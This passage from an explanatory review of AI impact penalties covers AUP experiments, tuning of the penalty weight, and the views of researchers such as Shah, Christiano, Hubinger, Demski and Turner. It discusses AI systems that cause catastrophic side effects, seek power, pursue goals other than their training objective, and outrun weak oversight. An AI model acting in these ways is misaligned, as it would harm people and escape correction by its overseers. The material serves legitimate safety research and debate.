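| Create cells on a static board with more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
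| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

AUP caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent on all four tasks, even though it had no information about green cells. The size of the benefit is less certain, because in a separate set of runs on the easy task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% in the other runs.

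The last task is the most relevant to chaos. A penalty on changed cells made the agent wander erratically there, because cells kept changing whatever it did. AUP, which penalized changes in ability, performed well, and this supports Turner's view. But the agent relied on a learned estimate of its abilities rather than a detailed forecast of the board, so the result provides little evidence about the highly capable forecasters that Lindner and colleagues worry about.

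It is also unclear why AUP worked. Turner and colleagues again suspect that abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. An auxiliary reward taken from a random projection of the screen, without the compressing network, cut side effects by 48% on the task with random cells but only slightly on the others. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the small gridworlds.

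SafeLife also leaves out the cases on which the argument about values depends. Any disturbance of a green pattern counts against the agent, so no side effect can be good. The tasks include no choice like the one in the chemical plant, where the smaller change is the harmful one, and no people who react to what the agent does. Turner and colleagues report their main results on the boards the agents trained on, and side effects tended to rise with the number of training boards. They did not test the harder removal tasks, or the navigation tasks in which the agent must cross either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that grow back.

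### Learning what people count as a big change

Other defenders accept that a measure needs some information about values but deny that this defeats the purpose. Krakovna asks only that a measure be easier to design than a system that learns human values in general. She thinks the method of Shah and colleagues plausibly meets that test, since it learns from the state of the room without asking anyone. She also suggested choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and relying on generalization for the rest.

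When Armstrong argued in 2021 that safe behaviour requires human values, Shah agreed that words such as "large" and "dangerous" depend on them. But he considered this a weak conclusion, because any very capable system will know a lot about human values anyway. Such a system could act like a well-meaning assistant and ask when it is unsure, which requires far less than a complete theory of what is good.

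Naiff and Goel give several reasons why learning what counts as impact should be easier than learning what is good:

- The measure has to be accurate only for small impacts. If the system must stay below an impact of 5, it makes no difference whether the measure puts a catastrophe at 50 or at 500.
- The designer knows in which direction to err. Rating a harmless action too high makes the system less useful, but it does not cause damage.
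- Rough proxies will do. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so much else that a measure can safely count it as a big change.
- People agree more about size than about worth. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

When people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest taking the highest rating anyone gives. If one person rates the removal of a hedge at 1 and another rates it at 8, the system treats it as 8. With many people this becomes very restrictive, because almost any action is a big change to someone.

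A measure learned in this way could solve the orbit problem and probably the chemical plant problem, since people would rate releasing toxic chemicals as a bigger change than releasing oxygen. It would not help with the captured carbon. People may agree that removing a lot of carbon dioxide is a big change, and a penalty on big changes would still discourage it.

Naiff and Goel propose training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, but caution that a system might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Researchers appear to have published little on learned side-effect measures in 2025 and 2026. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites a line of work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, but it dates back to 2020. They learn a penalty from feedback and let the system give up a limited amount of task performance to reduce side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for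 Scalable Oversight* lets designers replace AUP's measure of ability with any scoring function, so they must decide what the score should count.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers usually ask about the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, tests whether such agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. It measures how much weight a model already gives to an unstated harm, without an impact penalty.

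## Setting the penalty's strength and deciding whether to rely on it

After choosing a baseline and a deviation measure, the designer still has to set λ. Turner and colleagues interpret λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be, so a designer who distrusts the reward picks a higher λ. Lindner and colleagues add that λ usually also has to convert units, since a plant's output and its kilograms of waste are measured on different scales. Neither interpretation determines a value for λ, and in practice designers find one by trial and error.

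### Lowering λ until the system acts

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious procedure, in which the designer starts with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weakens it step by step until the AI does something that improves its task score. They don't consider this safe, because nobody knows how wide the range of useful penalty strengths is. The designer might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range and reach the dangerous one in the next step.

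For example, a system might have a good plan that earns 10 with an impact of 4, and a harmful plan that earns 24 with an impact of 10. Doing nothing scores 0.

| λ | Good plan (10 − 4λ) | Harmful plan (24 − 10λ) | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −16 | Nothing |
| 3 | −2 | −6 | Nothing |
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Good plan |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Harmful plan |

The good plan beats the harmful one only if λ is above 2.33, and it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 2.5. A designer who tries 4, then 3, then 2 goes straight from an idle system to a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can happen with any fixed step size, and that other common tuning methods have the same weakness. They recommend testing the system in a series of environments increasingly similar to the real one, much as a bank might run a trading program on historical prices and then on extreme inputs.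 Setting λ too low in a simulation does no real harm, but a λ that works there will work in the real world only if the rewards and impacts are similar.

If the harmful plan earns 30, no λ selects the good plan, because λ would have to be above 3.33 for the good plan to beat the harmful one and below 2.5 for it to beat doing nothing. In general, the plan with less impact can win at some λ only if it earns more reward per unit of impact. The good plan earns 2.5 per unit, while the harmful plan earns 2.4 in the first case and 3 in the second. The underlying problem, as the forum user Vaniver pointed out in the 2019 debate, is that if the specified reward greatly overvalues some outcome, the system will accept a large impact to get it, even when it measures that impact correctly.

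A hard cap on impact would work in both cases. Any cap of at least 4 but below 10 allows the good plan and excludes the harmful one, however much reward the harmful plan earns. The designer could also start with a cap of 0 and raise it one unit at a time, and the system would reach the good plan first. But the cap has to apply to every outcome, not just the average. With an average limit of 5, the system could toss a coin and carry out the harmful plan only on heads, for an average impact of 5 and an average reward of 15. A cap is also less flexible than a penalty, which is why Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty.

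Other remedies keep the penalty but widen the range of λ that works. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed limiting the task reward. If the reward in the example can't exceed 12, the harmful plan scores 12 − 10λ, and the good plan wins for any λ between 0.33 and 2.5. Turner argued that lowering λ steadily is safe if a catastrophe requires, say, ten times as much power as a reasonable plan. If the harmful plan earns 24 but has an impact of 40, the good plan wins for any λ between 0.39 and 2.5. However, the range disappears again if the harmful plan also earns ten times as much as the good one.

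Armstrong and Levinstein worry most that there may be no safe range for the penalty's strength. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done something, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. An AI that foresaw these effects would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

They therefore looked for ways to exempt the effects people want. In one scheme, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random choice takes its place. If the chosen stock later outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, with the AI on in one and off in the other. A lucky random choice would have made the owners just as rich, so their wealth adds nothing to the penalty. Other changes the AI makes still count.

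Another scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each AI calculates one coordinate on the assumption that the other is off, so it predicts that the laser will miss and that its own impact will be low. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. This works only as long as neither AI can observe that the other is on. In both schemes, people have to identify the wanted effect in advance and build an exception for it.

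### Being value-neutral, safe and useful at once

Shah argued that the difficulty goes beyond tuning. When Turner proposed AUP in 2018, Shah replied that an impact measure will struggle to be value-neutral (he said "objective"), prevent every catastrophic plan, and leave the system able to do something useful, all at the same time. He thought researchers had concentrated on the first two.

Turner had published a list of criteria for a good impact measure, and Shah tested the list with a deliberately useless penalty that is always 1.01. If a task's reward is at most 1, every action scores below 0 and the system does nothing. This penalty uses no information about human values and prevents every catastrophe the system might cause. Shah noted that it met all of Turner's criteria except one, which required the measure to correspond to a natural concept. He said even that failure was debatable,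 because it is fairly natural to count any departure from inaction as an impact. Turner answered that he had focused on ruling out bad actions and was considering another criterion.

Shah also gave a more practical example, designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that AUP, as it then stood, could not do this with low impact. He expected that relaxing the penalty enough to allow it would also allow some other goal and plan that would cause a catastrophe. One of his reasons was that people might learn enough from the robot's design to build a dangerous AI. He called this a weak claim and said he could not offer a concrete case in which AUP would certainly fail.

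Turner defended AUP by arguing that it responds to human approval without being told what people value. If an action makes people more likely to switch the agent off, it also changes the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so the penalty rises. Shah agreed that this could help, but thought it captured only part of what people want. An agent might know that people wanted it to stop an asteroid and still be unable to do so under the penalty. And if AUP worked mainly by responding to approval, Shah would regard it as a method of learning values rather than a value-neutral measure. Turner replied that the designer would still not have to supply any values.

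Shah said he believed the three-way conflict existed but had not proved it. Turner objected that it is hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He had worked on AUP for two months and had spent perhaps five minutes on how to make it less restrictive. He thought similar pessimism about earlier obstacles had turned out to be wrong and had held the field back. Shah then said the argument was convincing enough that anyone who designs an impact measure should explain why it does not apply.

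That demand is reasonable even without a proof, and the experiments described earlier don't meet it. AUP did well in SafeLife, but SafeLife contains no catastrophic plans, so it tests usefulness together with a much weaker kind of safety than Shah had in mind.

### Whether a sound measure would help

Even a measure that satisfied Shah might not address the dangers that matter most. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected people to lose control gradually. In his account, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, people understand less of what is happening, and competition leaves them no time to stop. He asked in what sense this outcome involves more impact than what people want AI to do. For example, they would want it to help negotiate agreements and improve institutions, which are also large changes. A penalty on large changes could hinder this work without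 preventing the gradual loss of control.

Christiano thought low impact would be the right aim if people had the technology to transform the world quickly, had all agreed not to use it that way, and mainly feared doing so by accident. He considered this situation unlikely. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but called this a patch for one problem.

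Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, objected that AUP aims to prevent only catastrophic side effects, so a system that meets this standard could still do serious harm while inventing a better gadget or advancing someone's career. Dai concluded that people could justify using AUP only to reduce risks to humanity's survival, where smaller harms might be worth accepting. Dai was limiting where AUP should be used, not arguing that it fails at its own aim. Dai added that safety researchers often don't make clear whether they aim to prevent only catastrophes or smaller harms too.

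Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared λ to a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other. He thought it was bad to depend on people leaving the slider near the safe end. Turner had listed the same concern. When many groups have powerful AI, the first to weaken the penalty too far, or drop it, could cause the disaster that everyone else is avoiding.

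Demski also warned that adding a slightly wrong penalty can make a goal worse. Changing one number in the previous section's chemical plant example shows how. If the reaction that releases 40 kg of harmless gas yields 101 and the one that releases 10 kg of toxic waste yields 100, a system with no penalty chooses the harmless reaction. A penalty of just 0.1 per kilogram lowers the scores to 97 and 99, so the system switches to the toxic one.

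Demski preferred methods that limit how hard a system optimizes, such as picking at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. He conceded that such a system might cause a catastrophe through carelessness, while a low-impact system would work hard to avoid one, but he thought carelessness was the easier problem to solve.

### What the trained system pursues

All the calculations so far assume that the system pursues the reward minus the penalty. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (Hubinger, 2019) questions this assumption. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on an objective, but the resulting model may pursue something else that happened to score well during training. Adding a penalty to the objective has little effect on a model that isn't pursuing that objective. Hubinger accepts that the penalty might cause training to produce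 a better model, but doubts that anyone could know whether it had.

A penalty could still help make the training objective itself match what people want. Hubinger thinks the penalty would then have to cover nearly everything people care about, so it would save no work. This is close to the objection that a useful measure cannot be value-neutral.

He sees more promise in using the mathematics behind AUP to check whether an optimization method serves some goals better than others. The check measures the standard deviation of the method's benefits across a set of goals. If a method improves the prospects of three goals by 5, 5 and 5, the standard deviation is 0. If it improves them by 9, 5 and 1, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is about 3.3. Hubinger worries that AI will be good at pursuing simple goals and poor at pursuing subtler human ones, which would gradually shift resources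 towards the simple goals. His test would look for that bias inside a model rather than penalize the model's actions. One difficulty, raised in the discussion below his post, is that no method can advance an impossible goal, such as building a perpetual motion machine, so including one would make any method look biased.

### Narrower uses for impact measures

Some defenders reply that critics expect too much. Matthew Barnett, another participant in these debates, argued that nobody meant an impact penalty to be a complete solution, and he distinguished four things it might do:

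- It could keep an AI cautious while it is still learning what people want. The AI might begin with laundry and dishes, and take on bigger responsibilities as evidence about human values accumulates.
- It could make training and testing safer by limiting what an unfinished model tries to do.
- It could restrict an AI built for one limited job, such as answering questions, so that it doesn't reshape the world in the process.
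- Research on impact could clarify related ideas, whether or not anyone ever uses a penalty.

The first three uses are more modest than controlling an advanced AI indefinitely, but the objections still partly apply to them. Using a penalty during training requires a way to constrain the goals that form inside the model, which is the problem Hubinger raised. Barnett found it difficult to imagine exactly how this would work. He also expected that limited AIs might lose out to competitors with no penalty. The objections don't apply to the fourth use because it doesn't depend on a working penalty. Barnett did not claim that the research deserved priority.

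Lindner and colleagues list many unsolved problems but still call impact penalties "a promising idea for building the next generation of safe AI systems". They suggest that the system should ask its designer about plans with high impact scores, which offers a way around the tuning problem. In the example with two plans, a system that asks about any impact above 3 would submit both, and a person could approve the good plan and reject the harmful one, even if the harmful one earned 30. Setting the threshold too low would waste time but not cause harm. However, the person has to understand a plan well enough to judge it, which becomes harder in the fast and complicated world that Christiano described. The measure also has to give dangerous plans high scores, because any that scored low would go ahead without a question.

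### How the builders' views changed

In 2020 Turner finished a series of essays on impact and assigned probabilities to its main claims. Several of these claims concern an idealized AUP, in which an agent achieves its goal without gaining power.

| Claim | Turner's probability |
|---|---|
| People feel an impact when their ability to get what they want changes | 95% |
| Badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an AI reason to seek power | 70% |
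| If so, the idealized AUP prevents catastrophe | 85% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, in systems less capable than people | 65% |
| A simple formula exists that prevents catastrophe, if the system pursues the objective it is given | 25% |

Together, the second and third figures imply a probability of about 60% that the claim about power is true and the idealized version works. Turner was much less confident that anyone could turn the idea into a simple formula, so he was more confident in his explanation of impact than in the prospect of a dependable penalty.

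In the same series he wrote that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Besides the risk that someone would weaken the penalty, he cited commercial pressure to skip safety measures that slow development, and he doubted that limiting any single agent would stop a gradual loss of control. He continued the research mainly for "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The research had already led him to a mathematical account of why many goals give an agent reason to seek power.

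Turner later added a warning to some of these essays, saying he now thought it was a mistake to treat a reward as a description of the goal a trained system will have. In practice, he wrote, reward mostly determines how training changes the system. This goes further than Hubinger's objection because it questions the assumption that the agent maximizes reward, on which most of the worked examples in this literature depend.

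Looking back on his doctorate in 2022, Turner wrote that AUP was "pointless" for aligning AI as capable as people, although he was still delighted that a single random goal could produce cautious behaviour in complicated environments. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, replied that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she too had moved on. But she still considered power-seeking worth studying.

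These judgements carry weight because both researchers had good reason to want the measures to succeed. However, they are not experimental results, and they concern aligning very capable AI more than the modest goal of building a robot that doesn't break things.

In October 2024 Turner reconsidered that modest hope as well. He had expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning in simulated games and robotics, but it came from language models that learn human concepts from text. The old examples now seemed "quaint" to him. He found it hard to imagine that a robot built on such a model would understand that its owner wanted a clean room and still smash the vases to finish sooner. The robot might well break them by accident because it predicted the results of its movements badly, but an impact penalty would not help much, since it relies on the same predictions.

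Turner wanted agents based on language models to check with him before they did anything with a large impact, and he thought AUP might someday help train them to do so. But he added that just telling the agent to ask might be enough.
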